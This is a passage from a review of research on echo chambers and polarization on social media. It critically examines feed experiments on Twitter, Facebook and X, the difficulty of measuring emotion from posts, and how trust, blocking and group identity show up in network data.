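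These numbers describe the sources of posts, not their content. A holiday photo from a conservative cousin counts as like-minded content for a conservative user, and so does a post in which the cousin criticises the Republican Party. The 75 per cent cut-off is also arbitrary, and a one-sided feed does not by itself make an echo chamber.

### Paying people to follow the other side

If people hold one-sided views because they never hear the other side, hearing it should moderate those views. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested this with Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. In October 2017, 1,652 of them answered ten policy questions, which placed them on a scale from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative). A week later, the researchers offered $11 to a random subset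 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media outlets and other organisations on the opposing side.

Republicans invited to follow the liberal account became 0.12 points more conservative on average, compared with those not invited. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. Exposure therefore did not moderate either group, and it seems to have had the opposite effect on Republicans.

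Bail and colleagues also report a larger effect among Republicans who paid more attention: 0.19 points for those who followed the account, 0.31 for those who could answer some of the weekly questions about its posts, and 0.60 for those who could answer all of them. Most of this increase comes from the estimation method, so it is weak evidence that more exposure caused a bigger change. The method divides the average effect of the invitation, 0.12 points, by the share of people who complied, on the assumption that the invitation affected only them. Of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group, 57, 38 and 17 per cent met the three standards of compliance. Dividing 0.12 by these shares gives 0.21, 0.31 and 0.72, close to the reported numbers. The average effect of 0.12 is therefore more reliable than the three larger estimates.

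The backfire that Bail and colleagues found among Republicans fits Nguyen's claim that exposure to opposing views can backfire in an echo chamber, but their study did not test it. They recruited ordinary partisans without checking whether they were in an echo chamber, and measured their policy views rather than whom they trusted. They also could not identify the cause. Republicans may have reacted to politicians and commentators, who are more extreme than most voters, or to seeing more politics of any kind.

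*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes another experiment with a more encouraging result, in which exposure to opposing news on Facebook over two months reduced affective polarization. That experiment used news outlets rather than opinion leaders and measured feelings about the other side rather than policy positions, so the two experiments do not necessarily conflict.

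### Showing people less from their own side

Nyhan and colleagues tried the reverse. From late September to late December 2020, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feeds of a random half of the participants. The analysis covered 23,377 consenting participants who answered at least one survey after the presidential election.

| Share of posts seen | Normal feed | Altered feed |
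|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Other sources | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

More of the replacement posts came from sources without a clear political leaning than from the other side. Among posts from sources with a clear leaning, the like-minded share fell from 72 to 56 per cent, so participants still saw more from their own side than from the other. They also became more likely to react to or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

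The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main political outcomes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. They also found no significant effects in 272 subgroup comparisons, some of which grouped people by how one-sided their feeds had been beforehand.

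This is strong evidence that a moderate change in one feed for three months has little effect on the average user's politics. But the change in political content was small. Participants with altered feeds saw about 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 for the others. If about 7 per cent of the missing posts were political, as in a typical feed, these participants lost only three or four like-minded political posts a day. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all like-minded content because even posts about other subjects can reinforce a political identity, but it is still unclear how large an effect to expect from such a change.

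They acknowledge several other limits. The experiment took place during a fierce election campaign, when few people change their minds, and it could not undo the effects of years of earlier use. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, and increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. Meta's involvement is another possible concern, although the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

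Critics of the echo chamber idea can argue from this result that like-minded posts do little harm, while supporters can reply that seeing a little more of the other side will not change the minds of people who distrust it. Of the eight outcomes, affective polarization is the closest to Nguyen's gap in trust, but it concerns political parties, not sources of information. Someone's dislike of Democrats could stay the same while their trust in a newspaper rose or fell.

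### Turning X's algorithm on and off

An earlier experiment replaced the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one and found no effect on political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that turning an algorithm off may not reveal what happened when it was turned on. They could run an experiment without X's cooperation because X lets users choose between "For you", a ranked feed that includes posts from strangers, and "Following", which in 2023 showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

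In the summer of 2023, researchers paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or ranked, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed, and the rest the ranked one. The table shows, in standard deviations, how people who switched feeds differed from those who stayed on their original feed. In the first four rows, a positive number means a more conservative position.

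| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| All political attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Rejection of criminal investigations into Donald Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

In the first four rows, all the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The changes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

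Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm causes the difference by changing whom people follow. Those who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, among participants who shared their feeds, the chronological feed would have shown 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who later turns the algorithm off will keep seeing posts from those accounts, which could explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect.

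The accounts that users followed because of the algorithm are a less convincing explanation for Nyhan and colleagues' result. Their experiment showed users fewer posts from all like-minded sources, including any such accounts, and attitudes still didn't change. People who had chosen X's chronological feed may also differ from those who kept the default, for example in how much control they want over what they read. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not rule this out.

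The X experiment shows that a feed can influence political opinions, but it does not show that a feed creates echo chambers. The algorithm slightly widened Democrats' exposure, raising the conservative share of the political posts they were shown from 5.4 per cent in the chronological feed to 9.3 per cent. For Republicans and independents together, the conservative share rose from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. The Democrats' feeds were one-sided mainly because of whom they followed. However, the algorithm also promoted activists, especially those on the user's own side.

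The effects in the two experiments were also small. The largest attitude effects on X were about 0.12 standard deviations, and the average effect on Republicans in Bail and colleagues' experiment was 0.11. Nyhan and colleagues' study was large enough to detect effects of that size but found none, so its result does differ, though only slightly. The studies also tested different changes on different platforms.

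### Reactions to single posts and effects on everyone

Neither of the large feed experiments changed affective polarization, but individual posts may affect it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users how each post made them feel about their own political side and the other. Compared with posts from a chronological feed, posts picked by the ranking algorithm made users feel better about their own side and worse about the other. These reactions might fade within minutes. However, Gauthier and colleagues note that other researchers changed affective polarization by moving hostile posts up or down the feed.

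Milli and colleagues also object that all experiments of this kind miss any effect an algorithm might have on what people post. If politicians learn that insults spread further, they may write more of them, and users with altered feeds will see those insults along with everyone else, so comparing the two groups would not reveal the effect. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether have the same limitation, though Gauthier and colleagues report that one from 2018 found that giving up Facebook reduced political polarization.

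Researchers can also study feeds with automated accounts, whose behaviour they control. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, a study of Twitter, the first accounts that a bot followed strongly affected what it later saw and shared. Bots that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the right, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 similar experiments on TikTok, where the algorithm picks almost everything users see, and also found asymmetries between the parties' feeds. Such audits can show what a platform recommends to a certain kind of account, but not how those recommendations affect people's opinions.

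### Does X promote posts that users dislike?

In August 2026, several news sites, including Engadget, reported that X was feeding its users posts designed to make them angry (Bonk, 2026, *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*). Gault (2026) wrote in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that the algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it". If so, X would be doing the opposite of creating a filter bubble.

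The reports came from Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, 715 US users of X installed a browser extension that collected their ranked and chronological feeds, and completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the security of society. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed these values.

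The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the order in which the values appeared in the feed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. For posts from the accounts people followed, the average correlation was 0.30, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. For the values the algorithm promoted among those posts, it was −0.15. The mismatch was mainly among Democrats (−0.23). For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero (−0.04), and in a second study it was slightly positive.

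Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People usually like and repost what fits their values, but Democrats more often replied to posts that did not. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a conservative post might therefore see more posts like it and argue with those too.

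The evidence for this feedback loop is thin. Only 6.8 per cent of the interactions were replies. If the same percentage applies to the 961 interactions with scored posts, which came from 149 people, the explanation depends on about 65 replies. The mismatch could also arise without a feedback loop. X's algorithm tended to promote tradition, conformity and security and to demote caring and the protection of nature. People who care most about the demoted values would see a mismatch even if X promoted the same values to everyone.

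Epstein and colleagues say that the loop still needs a causal test, but journalists described it more confidently than the researchers did. The study measured values rather than anger, and a post that emphasises tradition is not necessarily "ragebait". It also examined only how X ranked posts from accounts that users follow, excluding the posts that the ranked feed adds from accounts they don't follow.

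The explanation, if right, fits the hostile contact in the Dutch study of Zwarte Piet better than the idea of a sealed group. Epstein and colleagues did not test whether such contact makes people trust outsiders less.

The results may also be out of date. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *斯坦福大学研究* ("Stanford University research"), reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company changed the algorithm after the findings came out and now recommends about a tenth as much of this content. Outside researchers would have to collect feeds again to check his claim.

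## Why emotion is hard to read from posts

The headlines about "ragebait" on X were about anger, which Epstein and colleagues had not measured. Research on echo chambers has a similar problem. Alatawi and colleagues list emotional contagion, the spread of emotions from one person to another, as a common attribute of echo chambers. They add that echo chambers of this kind are hard to detect from either content or networks, but they don't explain why. One reason is that the studies they cite counted or classified emotional words, which don't reliably show what people feel.

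### Negative comments in two Facebook communities

In *Echo Chambers* (2016), Del Vicario, Vivaldo and colleagues studied about a million comments from 2010 to 2014 on 73 Italian Facebook pages, 34 about science and 39 about conspiracy theories. They assigned users to the science or conspiracy community if at least 95 per cent of their comments were on its pages. A program labelled each comment negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the researchers averaged each user's labels to measure sentiment. In both communities, users who commented more had more negative averages.

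Del Vicario and colleagues conclude that involvement in an echo chamber affects users' emotions. The effect could also run the other way, because people who are already angry may comment more. They also report that active users shift faster towards negativity, but the measure they used for this is flawed:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}(\text{Neg}_j - \text{Pos}_j)$$

Here T is the number of days on which the user commented, and Neg and Pos are the numbers of negative and positive comments on day j. Suppose two users each write six negative, two positive and two neutral comments. If one posts a comment a day for ten days and the other posts all ten in one day, δ is 0.4 for the first and 4 for the second, although their comments are equally negative. Since most users wrote more negative comments than positive ones, δ would tend to rise with activity even if nobody's mood changed. The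 average sentiment does not have this flaw, so the basic link between activity and negative comments still holds.

Zollo, Kralj Novak and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional Dynamics in the Age of Misinformation*, trained a program to classify comments as negative, neutral or positive, using about 20,000 comments labelled by 22 Italian speakers. Two annotators labelling the same comment agreed 72 per cent of the time, while the program agreed with the human label 64 per cent of the time. Like the annotators, the program confused negative with positive in only 3 per cent of cases, so most of its errors involved neutral comments.

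Zollo and colleagues also looked at posts that drew comments from both communities. Comments were mostly negative on 60 per cent of these posts, compared with 54 per cent of conspiracy posts and 27 per cent of science posts. These figures don't establish that contact between the camps makes people more hostile, because longer discussions tend to be more negative and are also more likely to include someone from each side. Counting individual comments, 48 per cent were negative on the shared posts and 49 per cent on conspiracy pages, so discussions involving both camps were no more negative than those on conspiracy pages.

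A negative comment also doesn't show whom the writer is angry with. If a conspiracy page accuses a drug company of hiding deaths, a follower who agrees with the post might reply "Murderers!" about the company, while a science enthusiast who disagrees might write the same word about the page's owners.

### Do emotions spread through a feed?

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested contagion by changing the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week in January 2012. A word-counting program called LIWC classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching list. Facebook hid a share of friends' positive posts from some users and a share of friends' negative posts from others. For each control group, it hid a similar number of posts at random. The researchers then counted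 the positive and negative words in the users' own status updates.

| Posts hidden | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The changes are measured in percentage points of all the words a person wrote. The largest was 0.02 standard deviations, about a sixth of the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues' feed experiment could detect. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so hiding positive posts led every five people to write roughly one fewer positive word between them. A tiny effect could still matter across a whole platform, and hiding part of a feed for a week is a mild intervention.

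It is less clear that the experiment changed people's emotions, because the researchers did not ask anyone how they felt. They argue that people were not just copying their friends' words, since seeing fewer positive posts also led people to write more negative words. That is a fair point, but people might have held back good news because their friends seemed gloomy. The experiment shows that a feed influences the emotional words people use, which is weaker than the paper's claim that "emotional states can be transferred".

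The experiment is now better known for the dispute over consent. Kramer and colleagues argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* describes an "enormous outcry" over consent and the lack of meaningful outside ethical review. Cornell University, where two of the researchers were based, had decided that its review rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Inder Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal PNAS, defended the decision to publish and noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research. But Verma was concerned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

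Other researchers have looked for contagion without altering feeds. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found that rain changed the emotional content of Facebook users' status messages, and also that of their friends' messages in cities where it wasn't raining. Because posts can't affect the weather, this is better evidence of influence than a correlation between friends. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) compared what Twitter users posted with what they had recently seen, using a null model to allow for other explanations. These methods avoid the ethical problem of altering feeds, but they still measure emotion through what people write.

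### Moral-emotional words and reposts

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, asked which words help a political post spread. They used one dictionary of moral words and one of emotional words, and called a word moral-emotional if it was in both, such as "hate". In 563,312 Twitter posts about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, each additional moral-emotional word went with about 20 per cent more reposts. If a post without such words would get R reposts, one with n of them would get

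$$R \times 1.2^n$$

A post that would otherwise get 10 reposts would therefore get about 14 with two moral-emotional words.

On gun control and climate change, these words increased reposts more among people on the author's side than on the other side, though the difference for gun control was barely significant. There was no clear difference for same-sex marriage. Brady and colleagues suggest that this pattern may help explain why political discussions often take place in echo chambers.

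The effects of positive and negative words varied by topic. Posts with negative moral-emotional words got more reposts on climate change but fewer on same-sex marriage, where the mood was mostly celebratory. Posts expressing sadness got fewer reposts on all three topics, while the effect of anger varied. A sentiment score that counts both sadness and anger as negative would hide this difference.

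Jason Burton and colleagues doubted that such correlations prove much. Bownds (2022) reports that in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, they invented an absurd rival theory, "XYZ contagion", and counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each post. More of these letters predicted more reposts in four of the six datasets. People don't share posts because of these letters, so the letters must have been associated with something else that affected sharing. The same could be true of moral-emotional words.

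*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), a later replication and meta-analysis, found an increase of 12 per cent per word across the available studies and 15 per cent in a large new one. The result also held when a language model, GPT-3.5, identified the moral-emotional content. The correlation is real, though smaller than the original study suggested. But replication does not fully answer the objection, because a hidden cause could produce the same correlation in every study.

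### Stance, sentiment and three kinds of emotion

These studies measured the words in posts but drew conclusions about writers and readers. A researcher might want to know five distinct things about a post. Suppose that, after a school shooting, a user called Dana writes: "Cowards in the senate are letting children die. Pass this gun law now."

| Concept | In Dana's post | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
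| Stance | For the gun law | Read the post with the law as the target |
| Sentiment | Negative | Score the wording |
| Expressed emotion | Anger | Ask readers, a model, or Dana what the post conveys |
| Felt emotion | Perhaps anger, but also perhaps grief, fear or very little | Ask Dana soon after the post |
| Reader's emotion | Perhaps hope in a supporter and resentment in an opponent | Ask each reader |

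None of these determines the others. Dana could be a bereaved parent, or a professional campaigner who writes ten such posts a day without feeling much.

Confusing sentiment with stance can lead a detector to connect the wrong people. Suppose Eli, who opposes the law, replies: "Cowards like you want to disarm my family. Kill this law." Farah supports the law and replies to Dana: "This is a sensible step." On a scale from −1 to 1, Dana's sentiment is −0.9, Eli's −0.8 and Farah's 0.2. A simple way to add sentiment to the social graph is to give each edge a weight of 1 plus the similarity between the two users:

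$$w_{ij} = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{|s_i - s_j|}{2}\right)$$

Dana and Eli, who disagree, have a similarity of 0.95, so the weight of the edge between them nearly doubles, to 1.95. The edge between Dana and Farah, who agree, gets only 1.45. An algorithm that avoids cutting heavy edges is therefore more likely to separate the allies than the opponents. Villa and colleagues' weights also reward similar sentiment, so they share this weakness. If the same formula used stance scores instead, with 1 for Dana and Farah and −1 for Eli, it would give the opponents a weight of 1 and the allies a weight of 2.

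Comparing whole communities can fail in the same way. Alatawi and colleagues describe a method that measures the emotional distance between two communities and takes a larger distance as a sign of a more polarizing topic. If the method scores only tone, two opposing communities that are equally angry will have a distance of almost zero.

Replacing sentiment labels with emotion labels wouldn't solve the problem, because Dana and Eli would both be labeled "anger". The detector also has to identify who each of them is angry with. Dana is angry with the senators who are blocking the law, and Eli is angry with the people who want it.

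### Disagreement among readers

Most emotion detectors learn from posts that other people have labelled. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), one of the largest collections of this kind, contains 58,009 English Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. Three people rated each comment, and two more rated it if no two of the first three agreed on any label.

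At least two raters agreed on a label for 94 per cent of comments, but three or more agreed for only 31 per cent. Agreement also varied widely by emotion, with a kappa of 0.75 for gratitude, 0.31 for anger and 0.19 for annoyance. People often say "thank you" when they are grateful but rarely say when they are annoyed. Anger and annoyance, which matter most for studying hostile groups, were among the hardest emotions to label.

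Some of this disagreement arises because the categories are so fine-grained. Demszky and colleagues trained the language model BERT on the labels and got an average F1 score of 0.46 for the full set. The score rose to 0.64 when they merged the emotions into six broad categories, and to 0.69 when they used sentiment groups. Broad categories are easier to predict, but they distinguish less between emotions such as anger and sadness.

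Demszky and colleagues required raters who were unsure to choose "neutral", so the label covers both calm comments and puzzling ones. They also removed comments with offensive terms and forums where more than 30 per cent of comments were neutral. This made the collection more balanced and less toxic, but also less like the discussions a detector would have to analyse.

Raters saw each comment without its author, its forum or the discussion around it. For example, the comment "Guilty of doing this tbph" ("to be perfectly honest") was labeled "remorse". That is probably right if the discussion was about texting while driving, but the writer was more likely joking if it was about eating cereal for dinner.

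### Authors against readers

Even when all readers agree on the emotion in a post, they can be wrong about what its author felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested this by asking 123 US social media users to submit their own posts from the past year and choose the emotions each one expressed. They then showed the 729 posts to other people and to five language models. For every post, three of the human annotators matched the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

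The table compares their labels with the authors' own. Precision is the share of the labels they assigned that the author had also chosen. Recall is the share of the author's labels that they also assigned. All figures are averages across the emotions.

| Annotators | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
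| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models did better than people overall, but only on recall. When they assigned an emotion, they were no more likely to be right than an annotator who resembled the author. Part of their advantage may come from the majority vote the researchers used to combine labels. The models agreed with each other more than the people did, so more of their labels would have survived the vote.

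A low score does not always mean that a reader seriously misunderstood a post. Readers had 28 categories to choose from, and a reader who chose "annoyance" when the writer chose "anger" got no credit. The writers also picked which posts to submit and may have left out their most hostile ones. They labelled the emotions their posts expressed, possibly months later, so their labels are not a record of what they felt at the time.

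A 2023 study led by the psychologist William Brady, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, came closer to measuring felt emotion. As Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) describes it, the researchers used machine learning to find Twitter users who were posting about American politics with high or low levels of outrage. They asked these users how outraged and how happy they had felt when writing a post, and the users had to answer within 15 minutes of posting. Later, 650 other people read the posts and guessed the answers. These readers overestimated the users' outrage but judged their happiness more accurately.

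Brady attributes this to people's tendency to notice and sometimes overinterpret negative information. Another possibility is that the readers understood the posts correctly but the posters had exaggerated. Goldenberg and Willer's commentary on the study, *Amplification of emotion on social media*, cites research suggesting that people express more anger online to signal group membership or to influence others. The posters might also have calmed down before answering, or been reluctant to admit how angry they were. Asking the same posters both what they felt and what they meant to express would help separate these explanations.

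Whatever the cause, if readers overestimate outrage, an emotion detector trained tor​eproduce their labels accurately will overestimate it too. Testing the detector on more labels from readers would not reveal the error, because those labels would contain the same bias. Two communities that argue in public could then seem angrier than their members are.

### Sarcasm, language and images

Sarcasm reverses the apparent emotion of a text. After a mass shooting, some supporters of gun control write "thoughts and prayers" to mock politicians who offer condolences but oppose new laws. A word counter would detect no anger in the phrase. A modern language model has probably been trained on examples of this use, but it must still distinguish mocking posts from sincere ones. Small groups also invent their own phrases, and a model that wasn't trained on them must infer their meaning from the discussion.

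A reader's background also matters. Li and colleagues' annotators did slightly better with posts by people who resembled them, and all the posters lived in the same country. Demszky and colleagues' raters were native English speakers from India, while Reddit's users come from many countries. The researchers defend this choice by citing evidence that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. This evidence supports the emotion categories, but someone in India may still miss a joke about American politics.

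Comparisons between languages used to require separate tools. *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* (2021) used one dictionary-based program for English posts and another for Japanese. Both gave scores from −1 to 1, but −0.5 from one might not mean the same as −0.5 from the other. An apparent difference between the two groups of users could therefore come from the programs' word lists. A single multilingual model avoids this problem, but it can still be less accurate in one language than in another.

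Many posts also convey emotion through pictures. More than half of the posts in Li and colleagues' study combined text and images, and both the people and the models saw screenshots of the whole post. A method that reads only text would miss the pictures, and on TikTok it would also miss the speaker's face and voice. The study's overall scores combine posts with and without images, so they don't show how well the models interpreted the pictures.

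### A small group with many posts

A community can look angrier than its members because some people post far more than others. Suppose 97 of its 100 members write one calm comment each, and the other three write 16 angry ones each. A third of the comments (48 of 145) are angry, but only 3 per cent of the members wrote them. Researchers who want to describe the members should therefore average each person's comments before averaging across people, while those who want to describe what a visitor reads should count every comment equally.

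In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on Reddit. Over 18 months, only 3.1 per cent of active accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, but those accounts produced a third of all content, toxic or not. People surveyed in the United States guessed on average that 41 per cent of accounts had posted such comments. They were good at recognising which comments counted as toxic, so misunderstanding the definition doesn't explain the error.

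However, the 3.1 per cent depends on a strict definition. It counts only comments that, by a Google program's estimate, at least 90 per cent of readers would find severely toxic. Lee and colleagues also tried lower limits.

| Minimum share of readers who would object | Accounts with at least one such comment |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 13.9% |
| 70% | 20.6% |
| 60% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

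People overestimated the number of toxic accounts at every toxicity threshold, but by only about 8 points at the lowest. The claim that a tiny minority is responsible applies to the most extreme comments, not to everything half of readers would find offensive. Frequent posters also have more chances to write at least one toxic comment, which partly explains why the toxic accounts produced so much of the content. Toxicity is also a judgement about language, and someone can write a cruel comment calmly or stay polite while furious.

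In another part of the 2023 outrage study, people who saw a feed with more outraged posts concluded that Twitter users in general were more outraged, based mainly on a few extreme posts. They also rated new outraged posts as more appropriate for the platform. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that platforms distort people's picture of public opinion by amplifying a small set of extreme voices. A researcher who judges a community's mood from its most visible posts could make the same mistake.

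### What better models can fix

Li and colleagues' test used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. Models have since become much better at labelling stance in conversations, which also requires understanding sarcasm and implied meaning. Current models would probably do better on emotion too, especially on slang, long discussions and images.

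Better models can also use context that researchers used to throw away. A model can read the discussion in which someone wrote "Guilty of doing this tbph", look at the attached picture and check how the same person usually writes. This only works if researchers collect that material and the platform gives them access to it. In Li and colleagues' study, telling the models the writer's age group, gender and race improved their labels only slightly, so a few facts about a person can't replace the conversation.

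Even a perfect reader would face other limits. Suppose 100 people post the same words, "Great, another election", and 60 of them are annoyed while 40 are pleased. A model given only the words can do no better than label every post "annoyed" and be right in 60 cases. More context may separate some of the annoyed from the pleased, but the posts will not reveal an emotion that the writer has successfully hidden or faked. When readers disagree about how a post comes across, there may be no single correct label. A model could instead estimate that 70 per cent of readers would see anger and 30 per cent humour, which is more informative than a majority vote.

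How much this difficulty matters depends on the question. A detector can distinguish Dana from Eli using only their stances or the targets of the anger they express, both of which language models can already label with some errors. But the claim that echo chambers make their members angrier is about felt emotion. To test it, researchers would have to ask people how they feel, including those who read without posting, preferably at several points before and after they join a group.

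## Why trust, identity and social position are hard to capture

Definitions of an echo chamber depend on social facts that platforms do not record: whom members believe, which group they feel part of, who has authority among them, what they are afraid to say, and whom they know elsewhere. All of these can leave traces in posts and links, but the same traces can have other causes.

### Disagreement, blocking and distrust

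The most obvious sign of distrust is a hostile reply. SEDA, one of the detectors in JECHO's tests, looks for connected groups whose members reinforce supporting opinions and reject dissenting ones. Its developers report that it finds such groups better than earlier methods. This improves on counting links, but people can reject an opinion without distrusting the person who holds it.

Suppose a doctor posts a study of a vaccine. One sceptic replies, "Your study had only 40 patients," and another, "You are paid to lie." Both replies would normally be recorded as negative edges, although the first accepts the doctor's figures and only the second denies the doctor's honesty. A third sceptic, who believes nothing that doctors say, may not reply. The Dutch study of Zwarte Piet by Keuchenius and colleagues also does not separate distrust from other disagreement, because it used a single negative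 label for disagreement with the person mentioned.

Blocking is a clearer sign that someone refuses to listen. In *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) created ten human-looking accounts, five Democratic and five Republican. Each account followed randomly assigned users, and the researchers checked who blocked it. Users were about 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. The reported difference was 5.7 percentage points, which implies that about 6 per cent of users blocked an account from the other party and 0.5 per cent blocked one from their own.

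A social graph doesn't distinguish an account that a user has blocked from one the user has never come across, because neither has an edge to the user. This difference is close to Nguyen's distinction between echo chambers, where people shut out other voices, and epistemic bubbles, where those voices are merely missing. Records of blocks would therefore help, but outsiders can't normally see who has blocked whom.

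Even blocking an account does not prove distrust. In a separate survey experiment, a key reason people gave for blocking was that they did not want to see anything the account posted, which could mean they expected lies or were just tired of politics. Blocking also seems to depend on what an account posts. In the Twitter experiments, where the accounts shared partisan news, Democrats blocked opponents more readily than Republicans did. This difference was much smaller in the survey, where the profiles had no posts.

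### An echo chamber full of opposing views

Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, has an "opposing views" section where outsiders can argue against its ideology. For *Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)*, Bright, Marchal and colleagues (2020) collected about 280,000 contributions from this section and six others between 2011 and 2013. They read the 1,468 posts that opened discussions in the "opposing views" section in 2012, classified each as for white nationalism, against it, or neither, and then examined how members responded.

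Critical posts got 2.3 times as many replies as supportive posts in the same section, which suggests that members were not avoiding opposing views. Members were also about 17 per cent more likely to post again after contributing to this section than after contributing elsewhere.

Bright and colleagues conclude that opposing views help keep the echo chamber going, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that members don't avoid critics. Supportive discussions in the section brought members back slightly more than critical ones did, and most of the effect came within 80 minutes, so people may have been following an ongoing argument. People who replied in the section had made far more earlier contributions than those who replied elsewhere, but this was equally true of supportive and critical discussions, so experienced members seem to like the section whoever starts the discussion.

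The study also could not detect some of the people whom critics might have persuaded. It counted as members only registered users who had posted elsewhere on the site and had never opened a discussion with a critical post. This definition excluded anyone who changed their mind and then opened such a discussion, as well as readers who left without ever posting.

Still, the replies fit Nguyen's account of distrust. Members repeated stock rebuttals, including the claim that people who call white nationalists racist are really attacking white people. This answers a criticism by questioning the critic's motives. Moderators sometimes said they allowed opposing views so members could practice arguing against them. New members could thus learn reasons to distrust outsiders in advance.

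However, like the Italian vaccine sceptics who cited official figures, members often used outside sources, including major news outlets, government statistics and academic studies. They took the material out of context to support claims about race.

A forum like this is a problem for detectors that look for missing links. Suppose 100 members have 400 reply edges among themselves, and each visiting critic gets replies from 20 members. With 40 critics, the group's conductance is 800/(800 + 800), or 0.5, the highest value Morini and colleagues allow for an echo chamber. One more critic raises it to 0.506, and the group no longer qualifies, although its members trust outsiders no more than before.

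The result could also depend on how a community-detection algorithm classifies the critics. Their only edges are to members, so the algorithm might put all 41 of them in the members' community. That community would then have no edges to outsiders and a purity of 100/141, or 0.71, so it would qualify again.

### Identity, status and norms

Group identity is the sense of belonging to an "us" as opposed to a "them". Researchers can ask about it indirectly in surveys. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* cites the finding that many voters would be unhappy if a relative married a supporter of the other party. Platforms have no equivalent record. A party name in a profile is a clue, but many committed supporters leave it out, and some people on the white nationalist forum Stormfront may have been trolling or trying out an identity.

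Cau and colleagues used Morini and colleagues' Reddit data to try to measure the stability of groups and what they call in-group attitudes. To measure stability, they took the users who were in a community in at least one of two successive half-years and calculated the share who were in it in both. This share peaked at 93 per cent in the discussions of discrimination but was mostly low in those about gun control.

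These figures probably overstate loyalty, because the researchers kept only users who were active in both periods and removed those who had posted just once. Suppose a community has 100 members in each half-year, but only 20 people belong to it in both, and the other 160 are active in just one. The overlap is 100 per cent among the 20 users who are kept, but only 20/180, or 11 per cent, across the full membership.

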